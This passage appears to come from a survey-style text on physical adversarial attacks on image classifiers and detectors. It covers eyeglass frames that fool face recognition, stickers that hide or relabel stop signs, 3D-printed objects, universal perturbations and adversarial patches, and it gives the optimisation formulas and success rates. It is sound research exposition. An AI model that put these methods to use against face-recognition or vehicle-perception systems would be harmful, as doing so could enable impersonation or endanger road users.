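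Kurakin and colleagues also showed some printed images to a phone app that used a different model, and the app misclassified them. This demonstrated transferability through a camera, but they did not measure how often it worked.

### Why the cruder changes survived

Unlike FGSM, the iterative attacks often change pixels by less than the full ε. Their perturbations are finer and depend more on exact combinations of pixel values. This makes them more effective on digital images, but printing and photographing the images disturbs those combinations.

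The results for the selected images support this explanation. Choosing images that the network mislabelled with high confidence should have helped the attacker. It did for FGSM, but for the iterative attacks the selected images had higher destruction rates than random ones. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative attacks often reach high confidence through subtle adjustments that don't survive photography.

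They also tested simple digital transformations on 1,000 images at ε = 16. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative examples, and fewer than 20% of those aimed at the least likely label. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, up to 80–90% of the iterative examples, but no transformation destroyed every adversarial example. A change in brightness leaves the differences between neighbouring pixels mostly intact, while blur averages them away.

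### Eyeglass frames

Kurakin and colleagues printed ordinary adversarial images without adapting them to the camera, but Sharif and colleagues designed theirs to be photographed. They changed only the colours of a pair of eyeglass frames, which people expect to see on a face. The frames covered about 6.5% of the image, and their colours could change by any amount, so the attacker no longer depended on changes smaller than the printing error.

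Sharif and colleagues called their untargeted attack "dodging" and their targeted one "impersonation". For impersonation, they looked for the perturbation r that would

minimise Σ loss(x + r, target) + κ₁·TV(r) + κ₂·NPS(r)

The sum runs over about 30 photographs x of the wearer, so one pair of frames has to work despite small changes in pose and expression. During the search, the method also randomly shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, because glasses move when someone wears them. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set the weights of the other two terms.

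Total variation (TV) adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels. Cameras are unlikely to capture abrupt differences accurately, so a smoother pattern is more likely to survive. The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that the printer cannot produce. For each pixel, it multiplies together the distances between the pixel's colour and each colour on a list of printable ones. Distances of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 from three printable colours would give a score of 0.09, and an exact match with any colour on the list would give zero.

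To build the list, the researchers printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the results to 30 representative colours. They also measured how the printer altered each colour, so that they could request the colour that would print closest to the one they wanted. Printing a pair of frames cost about $0.22.

Three of the researchers wore the frames in front of two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. In the last column, an impersonation counts only if the target's probability passed a security threshold, 0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger one.

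| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation target | Impersonation | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | B | 97.22% | Wearer C | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | C | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

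Dodging worked almost every time, but the success of impersonation depended heavily on the pair of faces. All of wearer C's dodging attempts against the smaller network failed with the standard frames, and C needed larger ones, covering 10% of the image, to fool it. The researchers suspected that the network associated glasses with C, the only one of the three who wore them in its training photographs.

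The conditions favoured the attacker. Wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows and kept a neutral expression, and the researchers knew both networks' weights. The researchers also attacked Face++, a commercial face-recognition service whose weights they did not know, but they only edited image files and did not test printed frames. All four attempted impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the attacker and target.

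### The objection from moving cars

A road sign grows larger and changes angle in a car's camera view as the car approaches. Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017) that these changes defeat physical attacks. They altered photographs of stop signs with FGSM, the iterative method and the 2013 search, printed them on A4 paper, and tested them on YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a network that finds and labels objects in a scene. For the iterative attack, the destruction rate rose from 32% at a distance of 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres.

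They then attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. In one run, it labelled a sign as a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car could ignore an attack that works only at some distances by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

Lu and colleagues had weaker evidence than their paper's title suggests. YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered printed signs at 1.5 metres, so few signs were available for comparison. In one small test, the attack worked better at the longer distance. At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 47% of signs altered with FGSM to fool a separate classifier, compared with 67% of unaltered signs. At 1.5 metres, it found 7% and 30%, respectively. More importantly, none of the attacks accounted for changes in distance or angle. Lu and colleagues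 recognised this gap and asked whether anyone could make an example that works under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be a curiosity with little practical impact.

### Averaging over random views

Athalye (2017) replied within about a week in *Robust adversarial inputs*, agreeing that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. Enlarging one altered picture of a cat by a factor of 1.002 made Inception v3 rank "tabby cat" above the attacker's label, "desktop computer". But Athalye included random rescaling and rotation in the search for an adversarial example, and found one that survived those changes.

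Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, named this method expectation over transformation (EOT). Let T be a range of transformations t, such as rotations, zooms and lighting changes. The attacker looks for the altered input x′ that will

maximise E over t in T of [log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ·d(t(x′), t(x))]

y* is the target label, P is the probability the network gives it, and E is the average over random transformations. The distance d measures how different the altered and original inputs look after the same transformation, and λ sets how heavily to penalise that difference. At each step, the attacker draws a batch of random views, computes the gradient for each, and moves x′ along the average gradient.

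Averaging the log probabilities across views favours an input that works moderately well in every view over one that works perfectly in only one. Suppose one candidate gives the target a probability of 0.99 in one view and 0.01 in two others, while a second gives it 0.6 in all three. Their average log probabilities are about −3.07 and −0.51, so the search selects the second if both look equally close to the original.

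For flat images, Athalye and colleagues used rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, scaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, shifts, noise and changes in brightness. They made adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen target label. Across random views, the network gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average and a correct label 0.9% of the time.

They then applied EOT to the surface colours of three-dimensional objects. For a fixed position and lighting, each pixel in a simple computer rendering is a weighted sum of the surface colours plus a constant, so the attacker can calculate how each colour affects the network's output. In simulation, 200 such objects received the target label in 83.4% of views on average. For objects they planned to print, they also added camera noise and the printer's colour errors to the random changes.

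Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, then photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. The network correctly classified copies printed without the adversarial changes every time.

| Printed object | Target label | Other wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
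| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The turtle disproves the general claim that changing the angle defeats physical attacks. It is weaker evidence about road signs, because the simulated camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, whereas a car can approach a sign from far away. Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation, so an attack that works over more distances may have to be more visible.

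### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tested road signs directly. Their main attack used black and white stickers, shaped so that people might take them for graffiti. They looked for the perturbation δ that would

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(M·δ) + E[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)]

The mask M is 1 where the stickers go and 0 elsewhere. The first term limits the size of the change, and the second is the printability score from the eyeglass attack. The third term averages the loss J for the target label y* over many pictures xᵢ of the sign, where Tᵢ rotates and resizes the stickers to match each picture. Some pictures had simulated changes, and others were real photographs taken at different distances, at different angles and in different light, which might capture effects that a simulation misses.

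To decide where to place the stickers, the researchers first let the attack change the whole sign, with a penalty that favours altering only a few areas. This showed where the classifier was most vulnerable. They then put the mask over those areas and ran the search again.

They attacked two classifiers. One recognised 17 types of US sign, and the other was trained mostly on German signs, with US stop signs added. For the lab tests, they photographed each altered sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. For the drive-by tests, they mounted a phone in a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign, approached at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier gave the sign the speed-limit label they had chosen.

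| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier | Lab photographs | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti words | US signs | 66.67% | Not reported |
| Black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The US classifier labelled every frame of the unaltered sign correctly, so movement and blur alone don't explain the errors. An attack that works in 84.8% of frames would also usually survive the majority vote that Lu and colleagues had proposed. But the researchers had cropped each frame to the sign by hand. When they cropped less precisely, the stickers produced the chosen label in about 70% of cases on the US classifier and 60% on the German one. They produced a wrong label of any kind, which could still be dangerous, in 90% of cases on the US classifier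 and 100% on the German one.

### Classifiers and detectors

The next dispute was over the hand cropping. A classifier gives one label to an image that mostly shows a sign, but a car needs a detector, which searches a whole scene, draws boxes around objects and labels them. Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the sticker team's videos. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), they reported that both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

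They argued that the drive-by test was easier than it looked because close cropping and resizing remove most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector's boxes rarely fit an object exactly, so the adversarial pattern appears in a slightly different place within each box. The detector can also use the sign's surroundings. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical attack on a detector, not that detectors were immune.

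In *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (December 2017), Eykholt's team reported fooling the object detector YOLO. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, published the same month, Lu, Sibai and Fabry described printed signs that fooled another detector, Faster R-CNN, but only with large, obvious changes. Faster R-CNN missed their most effective sign in 34 of 35 frames when trees were behind it, although it found an ordinary sign nearby in 29 of 35. When sky was behind the altered sign, the detector found it in 22 of 24 close-up frames. Attacks confined to a small part of the sign worked only occasionally.

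Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, had more success with stickers. The YOLO v2 detector divides an image into a 19 by 19 grid and proposes five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. To hide a stop sign, the attack has to keep the stop-sign probability below the detection threshold in every box. The researchers therefore minimised the highest stop-sign probability in any box, averaged over simulated changes in the sign's position, size and perspective.

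| Alteration and detector | Frames fooled indoors | Frames fooled outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers, YOLO v2 | 85% | 63.5% |
| Same poster, Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

These results answered the challenge Lu and colleagues had set in October, but they only covered distances up to about 30 feet. Transferability was also much weaker outdoors, where the poster designed for YOLO fooled Faster R-CNN in fewer than half of the frames. A pattern designed to withstand movement and imprecise bounding boxes can still fool a detector, but the attacker has to make larger changes and accept more failures.

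All these attacks also require the attacker to alter each object. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an attack that avoids this by putting a sticker with dots on the camera lens.

### Tests on commercial systems

A complete driving system has more protection than a detector alone because it can combine many frames, track objects between them and store earlier detections. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using printed signs made without access to the car's model. The signs fooled the car consistently in real driving.

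Later tests found that these attacks do not succeed on every car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reported the first large-scale measurement of them on commercial systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against certain functions of certain systems, but success rates across all the systems were much lower than expected. One likely reason is "spatial memorization", in which a car keeps a sign in memory after detecting it. To hide a stop sign from such a car, an attacker may have to prevent detection in almost every frame, so stickers that fool a detector in 63.5% of frames would probably fail. Spatial memorization could also help an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, since a brief false detection might persist.

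*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) makes the same distinction between fooling one component and affecting the whole car. It cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that attacks with misdetection rates above 70% can still have no effect on a full system with tracking, planning and control. But it cites another attack, by Sato and colleagues, that used altered patches of road surface to steer cars with automated lane centring out of their lanes before a driver could react.

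Simulation results still do not fully predict how well an attack works in the physical world. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) designed camouflage for vehicles in CARLA, a driving simulator, then printed it on film and wrapped it around a 1:18 scale model car. The attack succeeded 65.71% to 72.76% of the time against three groups of vision models. This was lower than in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes did not closely match the real ones.

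The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes black and white stripes that can cause depth-estimation software to misjudge how far away an obstacle is. An autonomous vehicle or robot relying on that estimate might make an unexpected manoeuvre or hit the obstacle, even if it had identified the obstacle correctly.

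## The adversarial patch

Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers for stop signs, and Sharif and colleagues fitted each pair of eyeglass frames to one person's face. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) presented a printed sticker that does not depend on the scene. A network will often label a photograph containing the sticker "toaster", whatever else is in view. A month later, *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) showed a similar effect from a much smaller pattern in a corner of the image, and disputed the explanation given in *Adversarial Patch*.

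### One perturbation for many images

Most attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked instead for a single perturbation v that changes a network's label for most images. It has to meet two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ε and P(f(x + v) ≠ f(x)) ≥ 1 − q

where P is the probability over natural images x, and q is the share of images on which the attack may fail.

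Their method builds v from a set of training images. It starts with v = 0 and goes through the images one at a time, adding v to each. If v doesn't change an image's label, the method uses DeepFool, the group's earlier attack, to find the smallest extra step that does, and adds that step to v. Whenever the size of v exceeds ε, the method projects v back to the limit. It goes through the images repeatedly until v changes enough of their labels.

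The table shows how often perturbations with an L∞ limit of 10 brightness levels changed the labels of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Each perturbation was made using 10,000 other photographs.

| Network tested | Perturbation made for the same network | Made for VGG-19 | Made for GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 64.0% | 46.2% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 57.2% | 43.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 53.6% | 78.9% |
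| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.5% | 39.2% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 39.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 58.0% | 45.5% |

These fooling rates measure how often the network's label changed, including on photographs it had mislabelled from the start. A perturbation made from only 500 photographs, fewer than the number of ImageNet classes, changed GoogLeNet's label on more than 30% of new test images. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a distortion of this size, about 4% of the brightness range, is often just perceptible to people, which is why the original paper calls the perturbations "quasi-imperceptible".

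Goodfellow and colleagues had argued in 2014 that a perturbation can work on different images because its direction matters most. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also looked for an explanation in direction, by computing the smallest successful perturbation for each of many images. Most of these perturbations had directions close to a small subspace. If the directions had nothing in common, a universal perturbation would have to be about as large as random noise that fools the network, which is at least ten times the size of theirs. A random perturbation from a subspace with only 100 dimensions, out of more than 150,000, fooled CaffeNet on about 38% of new images, compared with 10% for ordinary random noise of the same L2 size and 85% for their universal perturbation.

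Training on universal perturbations helped only a little. After five extra passes through a training set in which about half the images had one added, a new universal perturbation still fooled VGG-F on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. After another round of the same training, the rate was 80.0%.

The attack is untargeted, meaning that the attacker does not choose the wrong label. Most images ended up with one of a few "dominant" labels, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest occupy large regions of image space.

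### Replacing pixels instead of adding to them

A universal perturbation changes every pixel, which is easy in an image file but hard in a physical scene. Brown and colleagues confined the change to one region and dropped the limit on how much each pixel can change. Their patch replaces the pixels in that region instead of adding to them as a perturbation does.

Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.2 in a dark photograph and 0.8 in a bright one. Adding 0.04 gives 0.24 and 0.84, so the result still depends on the photograph. A patch with a value of 0.9 at that point replaces the pixel, giving 0.9 in both. Inside the patch, the network receives the same numbers whatever the original image contained, and only the surroundings vary. The drawback for the attacker is that the patch is visible, and the natural measure of the attack's size becomes the share of the image that the patch covers.

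To describe the replacement, Brown and colleagues define an operator A(p, x, l, t). It applies a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size, to the patch p, then pastes the result into the image x at location l. The attacker looks for the patch that will

maximise E over x, t and l of [log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

where ŷ is the target label and E is the average over random images, transformations and locations. This is a variant of expectation over transformation, the method behind the 3D-printed turtle. The turtle's designers averaged over views of one object, but here the average also covers the images, so the patch has to work against any background.

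### The toaster sticker

Brown and colleagues used five ImageNet networks: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They compared four ways of filling the patch:

- **White-box, single model:** They trained a patch on one network and tested it on the same network.
- **White-box, ensemble:** They trained one patch on all five networks together and averaged its success over the five.
- **Black-box:** They trained a patch on four networks and tested it on the fifth.
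- **Control:** They pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster.

For each patch size, Brown and colleagues pasted the patch at random locations in 400 randomly chosen test images. They plotted the success rates but did not list them. According to Karmon and colleagues' summary of the white-box results, a patch had to cover about 10% of the image to work in about 90% of the tested conditions. Su and colleagues changed only one pixel, or 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image. Brown and colleagues point out that a one-pixel attack has to fool only one known network on one image and can accept any wrong label.

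The black-box test reflects a real attacker's lack of access, but its difficulty depends on which network the researchers leave out. VGG16 and VGG19 have very similar designs, and universal perturbations transferred between them about 73% of the time, more than between most other pairs. A patch trained on one would therefore have an advantage against the other.

The control matters because a photograph with a picture of a toaster in it does, in a sense, contain a toaster. If an ordinary picture had worked as well as the patch, the experiment would have shown only that networks sometimes choose the wrong object in a crowded scene. The picture of a real toaster did much worse, so most of the patch's effect came from optimisation. In at least one other patch attack, an ordinary picture worked better. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) inserted either an optimised patch or an unoptimised picture of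 a robot gripper into the camera images of a robot-control model. In the milder of two attack settings, the robot's success rate was 46.8% with the patch and 30.4% with the picture. In the harsher setting, the rates were 26.0% and 4.4%. The model may have confused the picture with the robot's own gripper, which would give an ordinary image an unusual advantage.

For a physical test, Brown and colleagues printed the ensemble patch on an ordinary colour printer. VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed the printed patch on the table, leaving the banana in full view, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. This was a white-box attack, because VGG16 was one of the networks they had used to make the patch.

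The sticker transferred less well to Demitasse, a third-party image-recognition app for phones. It had some effect only when it filled a large part of the picture. Brown and colleagues suggested this may be because, unlike Sharif and colleagues with the eyeglass frames, they had not adjusted the sticker's colours to what a printer can reproduce. They also advised readers who printed the sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

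They then tried to make the patch look harmless. One version combined a tie-dye pattern with the shape of a peace sign. During training, they penalised the L2 distance between the patch and the tie-dye pattern to keep the two similar. The disguised patch kept much of its effectiveness, but Karmon and colleagues estimated from the plots that it had to cover about 35% of the image to match an undisguised patch covering 10%.

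Brown and colleagues argue that an adversarial patch can be dangerous even when it is easy to see. Nobody checks every image an automated system processes, and a person who notices a colourful sticker may take it for art. An attacker can also design the patch once and post it online for others to print.

### A smaller patch away from the object

Karmon and colleagues were more interested in the weaknesses of image classifiers than in physical attacks, so their patches did not have to survive printing, rotation or changes of size. They attacked Inception v3 with a 42-by-42-pixel square in a 299-by-299-pixel image, just under 2% of the area. They placed it near the corners, where it was least likely to cover the main object. The eyeglass frames and stop-sign stickers had covered parts of the object the network was supposed to recognise.

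The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

where m is a mask with a value of 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere, δ holds the patch's pixel values, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. (The running text of the paper has a minus sign before the second term, but its algorithm and its main formula have the plus.) The attacker chooses δ to maximise

M(target | x′) − M(source | x′)

where M is the network's logit for a label and the source is the label it gave the original image. Carlini and Wagner had also used a difference between logits, but they stopped rewarding the attack once the target led by a set margin. Karmon and colleagues continued until the target reached a probability of 90%.

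They tested patches with two ranges of pixel values. In the "image domain", every value stayed between black and white. In the "network domain", values could go beyond that range, which they compare to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye. No image file or printed sticker can contain such values, so only the image-domain results describe an attack someone could carry out with a picture.

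Their first patches, all in the network domain, were each made for one image and one location. They produced 90% confidence in the target in 79% of 110 attempts, although another passage in the paper gives 75 out of 100. The target ranked first in 91% of attempts, and the label changed in 98%. But moving a patch by a single pixel restored the original label with high confidence. A patch also failed in a different image unless the researchers copied a border of the original image along with it.

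They fixed this as Brown and colleagues did, by training each patch on random images and locations. They used 100 training images and made patches for 14 target labels. The table shows the results on 100 new images, with each patch in the bottom right corner.

| Result | Image domain | Network domain |
|---|---|---|
| Target label with at least 90% confidence | 28.3% | 43% |
| Target label ranked first | 74.1% | 89% |
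| Original label no longer ranked first | 78.9% | 100% |

The attack may have been harder in the corner. When they moved the network-domain patches across the whole image in steps of two pixels, the target class reached 90% confidence at an average of 83% of the locations.

Success also varied widely between target labels, which the averages don't show. In the image domain, the patch for "baseball" gave its target an average probability of at least 0.80 on 38 of the 40 kinds of image that Karmon and colleagues list. The exceptions were hatchets (0.50) and academic gowns (0.18). The patch for "volcano" gave its target an average of at most 0.49 on any of the 40. Karmon and colleagues cautiously suggest that a small patch can imitate a baseball's local texture more easily than a volcano's overall shape.

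Many of the patches looked like miniature versions of their targets, with recognisable fur, eyes or beaks. As with the toaster picture, this raises the question of how much of the effect came from optimisation. Karmon and colleagues did not test ordinary pictures of the targets at the same size, so their results do not answer it. None of the patches covered the main object in the scene, so a person would still name that object.

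### Effects of size and position

The two papers seem to conflict on patch size, since one attack needed about 10% of the image and the other only 2%. Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, rebuilt both attacks and tested them on the same networks with 400 ImageNet photographs. The table shows how often each attack produced its target label when it aimed for 90% confidence.

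| Share of image covered | LaVAN, Inception v3 | Toaster patch, Inception v3 | LaVAN, VGG-19 | Toaster patch, VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 57.5% | 19.8% | 71.4% | 55.1% |
| 5% | 90.7% | 67.8% | 88.2% | 68.4% |
| 10% | 99.0% | 80.4% | 99.8% | 91.0% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Hayes used the version of LaVAN that makes a new patch for each image, while the toaster patch by Brown and colleagues had to work on every image and tolerate rotation and changes of scale. Much of the difference in size is therefore due to the toaster patch's harder task.

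The success of a "universal patch" still depends on where it is placed. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, moved existing patches over ImageNet photographs in steps of two pixels and recorded a ResNet-50's prediction at each location. With a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, one design caused an error in at least one location in 84% of the photographs, and another did so in 94%. At random locations, the same two designs caused errors only 39% and 32% of the time. Placing them over the main object, which a separate network located, raised these rates to 46% and 36%.

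In about 70% of the photographs, even a patch of 10 by 10 pixels caused a wrong label, of any kind, in at least one location. (Kimhi and colleagues say that this patch covers about 2% of the image, but 100 pixels out of 50,176 is 0.2%.) They did not test plain squares of the same size, so some of the errors could have come from the patch hiding part of the main object.

Newer networks are vulnerable too. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, ran both original attacks on two older designs and two Swin Transformers, a type of network that did not exist in 2018. With "toaster" as the target and a patch covering 14% of the image, each attack succeeded at least 93% of the time on each of the four networks.

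### The dispute over salience

Brown and colleagues believed, without testing it, that their patch exploits the design of image-classification tasks. A photograph may show several objects, but its label names only one, so a network has to learn to pick out the most "salient" item. A patch can then determine the network's answer by being far more salient than any real object. The researchers expected an object detector, which labels each object separately, to report a toaster where the patch is and label everything else as usual.

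Karmon and colleagues repaired patched images to test whether the network's mistake depended on the patch. If it did, they reasoned, the repair should concentrate there. They took gradient steps over the whole image until the network gave the original label again, or until it stopped giving the target label, and recorded how much each pixel changed. When they repaired a picture of a killer whale that the network had labelled "baseball", many of the changes fell on the whale's body. For a sports car labelled "iPod", the repair barely changed the patch.

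They repeated this on 2,800 patched images and found the 42-by-42 square that had changed most in each, measured by its largest single change and by the sum of its changes.

| Patches | Largest change: overlap with patch | Sum of changes: overlap with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Network domain | 0.4–0.5% | 0.13–0.15% |
| Image domain | 0.6–0.7% | 5.2–5.4% |

A square placed at random would overlap a patch in the corner about 2.7% of the time. By most of these measures, the repairs overlapped the patch less than a random square would, and only the sum for image-domain patches was above chance. Karmon and colleagues concluded that the network often does not identify the patch as the cause of its mistake.

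The problem with this inference is that the repair is also a targeted adversarial attack, aimed at the correct label, and it can use the 98% of the image outside the patch. Earlier attacks had shown that faint changes almost anywhere in an image can alter a network's answer. The test finds the easiest way to restore the correct label, which can differ from what changed it. An intense patch might also push parts of the network to a point where small changes to the patch's pixels have little effect.

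Other tests gave different results. Hayes traced the predicted label back to the pixels with guided backpropagation, which keeps only the signals that support the label. For both attacks, the resulting maps generally had dense clusters around the patch. He tested this indirectly by blanking out such clusters in images classified by VGG-19. With patches covering 2% of the image, this restored the right label for 96% of the successful toaster patches and 98% of the successful targeted LaVAN patches. It worked for only 63% of untargeted patches, which the attacker stops optimizing as soon as the label changes. How much a patch stands out may therefore depend on how far the attacker keeps optimizing it after reaching the wrong label.

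In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) measured salience with Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that contribute most to a label. They put patches covering 8.2% of the image in a corner and measured how much of the target label's heat fell inside them. For ordinary targeted patches, the share was 76% on a VGG19 network and 62% and 71% on two other networks. These results support Brown and colleagues.

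They then trained new patches with a penalty for heat inside the patch. On the VGG19 network, the share of heat there fell to 6.8%, less than the patch's share of the area. These patches still produced the target label 78% of the time, compared with almost 100% for ordinary ones, so a patch doesn't need to stand out on a heat map to work. Subramanya and colleagues also made ordinary universal patches for 20 labels on another network, one per label, and some of these did not stand out either. For 17 labels, between 48% and 98% of the heat fell inside the patch, but the figures were 17% for "horse", 1% for "plant" and 0% for "bus". These three patches still succeeded at least 92% of the time.

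Subramanya and colleagues argue that the heat maps are misleading. Only the patch's pixels had changed, so the patch must have caused the new label, and an accurate map would highlight it. The same argument applies to the repair test. When a gradient method misses a patch, that is evidence about the method as well as the network. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) nevertheless calls the salience claim "invalidated", which is too strong.

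A small patch can outweigh a larger object if its features are strong enough. Many image networks divide the picture into a coarse grid, compute a list of features for each cell, and average the lists before choosing a label. Suppose 15 cells show a banana and each adds 2 to the banana score, for a total of 30. If a patch affects only 9 cells but adds 4 to the toaster score in each, the toaster total is 36 and the network chooses "toaster".

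In *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (2021), Yu, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in a ResNet-50, using Karmon and colleagues' attack with patches that covered 5% of the image. The change in the features at the patch's position was about as large as the average length of a normal feature list in an early layer, and 3.39 times as large by the last layer. Yu and colleagues explain that a patch mostly affects the cells near it, so it can dominate the average only by making their features unusually large.

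This supports a version of the salience explanation, in which the patch produces a stronger internal signal than ordinary objects do. It also suggests why the two original papers could both be partly right, since a patch can dominate the average even if the image is easiest to repair outside the patch. The calculation does not directly apply to VGG16, the network in the banana demonstration, because its final layers do not average over the grid.

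Researchers still use both accounts. *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) found that patches designed to hide people from an object detector often had much higher Grad-CAM scores than the rest of the picture. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) attributes the success of patches to networks giving too much weight to salient local features. But Dutta and Zhang designed faint patches that blend into the image, and in about 70% of cases the hottest point on the Grad-CAM map lay outside the patch. In a study with 28 participants, people picked out the altered image only 4.2% of the time. Because Dutta and Zhang trained these patches to be inconspicuous, their result is weak evidence about why a bright toaster sticker works.

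## Why patches are treated as a separate subclass

Under the NIST taxonomy, an adversarial patch is an ordinary evasion attack. Researchers still study patches separately from faint perturbations because the attackers face different limits. Defences designed for one limit often fail under the other, and some rely on the attacker being confined to one region of the image.

### The two limits side by side

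Let x be the original image and x′ the altered one, with all values between 0 and 1. An attacker with an L∞ limit may produce any image for which

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i

A patch attacker may produce any image of the form

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ z

where the mask m again marks the patch's region and z can hold any valid pixel values. The attacker usually chooses where the region goes, and the limit applies to its size.

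Each limit allows changes that the other forbids. Brightening every pixel by 5 levels out of 255 is within an L∞ limit of 8 levels, but it breaks the patch limit because it alters the whole image. Turning a single pixel from black to white is within the patch limit, but it changes that pixel by 255 levels, far more than the L∞ limit allows. Only faint changes confined to a small region satisfy both limits.

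The table compares the limits for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains 150,528 values. The last row is for an attacker who can change as many pixels as the patch covers but can scatter them anywhere.

| Attacker's limit | Values that can change | Largest change to one value | Largest L2 change | Largest sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by up to 8/255 | 150,528 | 0.03 | 12.2 | 4,722 |
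| One patch of 32 by 32 pixels (2%) | 3,072 | 1 | 55.4 | 3,072 |
| Any 1,024 pixels | 3,072 | 1 | 55.4 | 3,072 |

Neither attacker is stronger in general. The patch can be more than four times as large as the faint perturbation in L2 norm, but the faint perturbation can be larger when the absolute changes to all pixels are added up. In a linear classifier whose weights all have the same magnitude, this sum determines how far the score can move, so the faint perturbation would do more damage.

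The last two rows are identical because norms don't depend on where the changes are, but a patch attacker has far fewer choices of which pixels to change. A 32-by-32 patch has 193 × 193 = 37,249 possible positions, while there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,024 pixels from 50,176. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) describes this difference as a "contiguity constraint" that reflects common physical limitations. A sticker comes in one piece, and an attacker can't easily recolour a thousand separate points on a real object.

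Many patches are also universal, but they do not have to be. The first patches that Karmon and colleagues made each worked on only one image.

### How the distinction arose

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues explained how their printed photographs differed from the eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues. They could change every pixel, but only slightly, whereas Sharif and colleagues could make large changes, but only to the pixels on the frames. Kurakin and colleagues listed this as one of three differences between the papers and did not propose a new category.

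A year later, Brown and colleagues focused their paper on this change of limit. They argued that an attacker who does not need to hide a change may prefer a large one, especially if the defender has trained the model to resist small ones. Karmon and colleagues, who put "localized and visible" in their title, contrasted their noise both with faint changes to the whole image and with the eyeglass frames, which cover part of the face.

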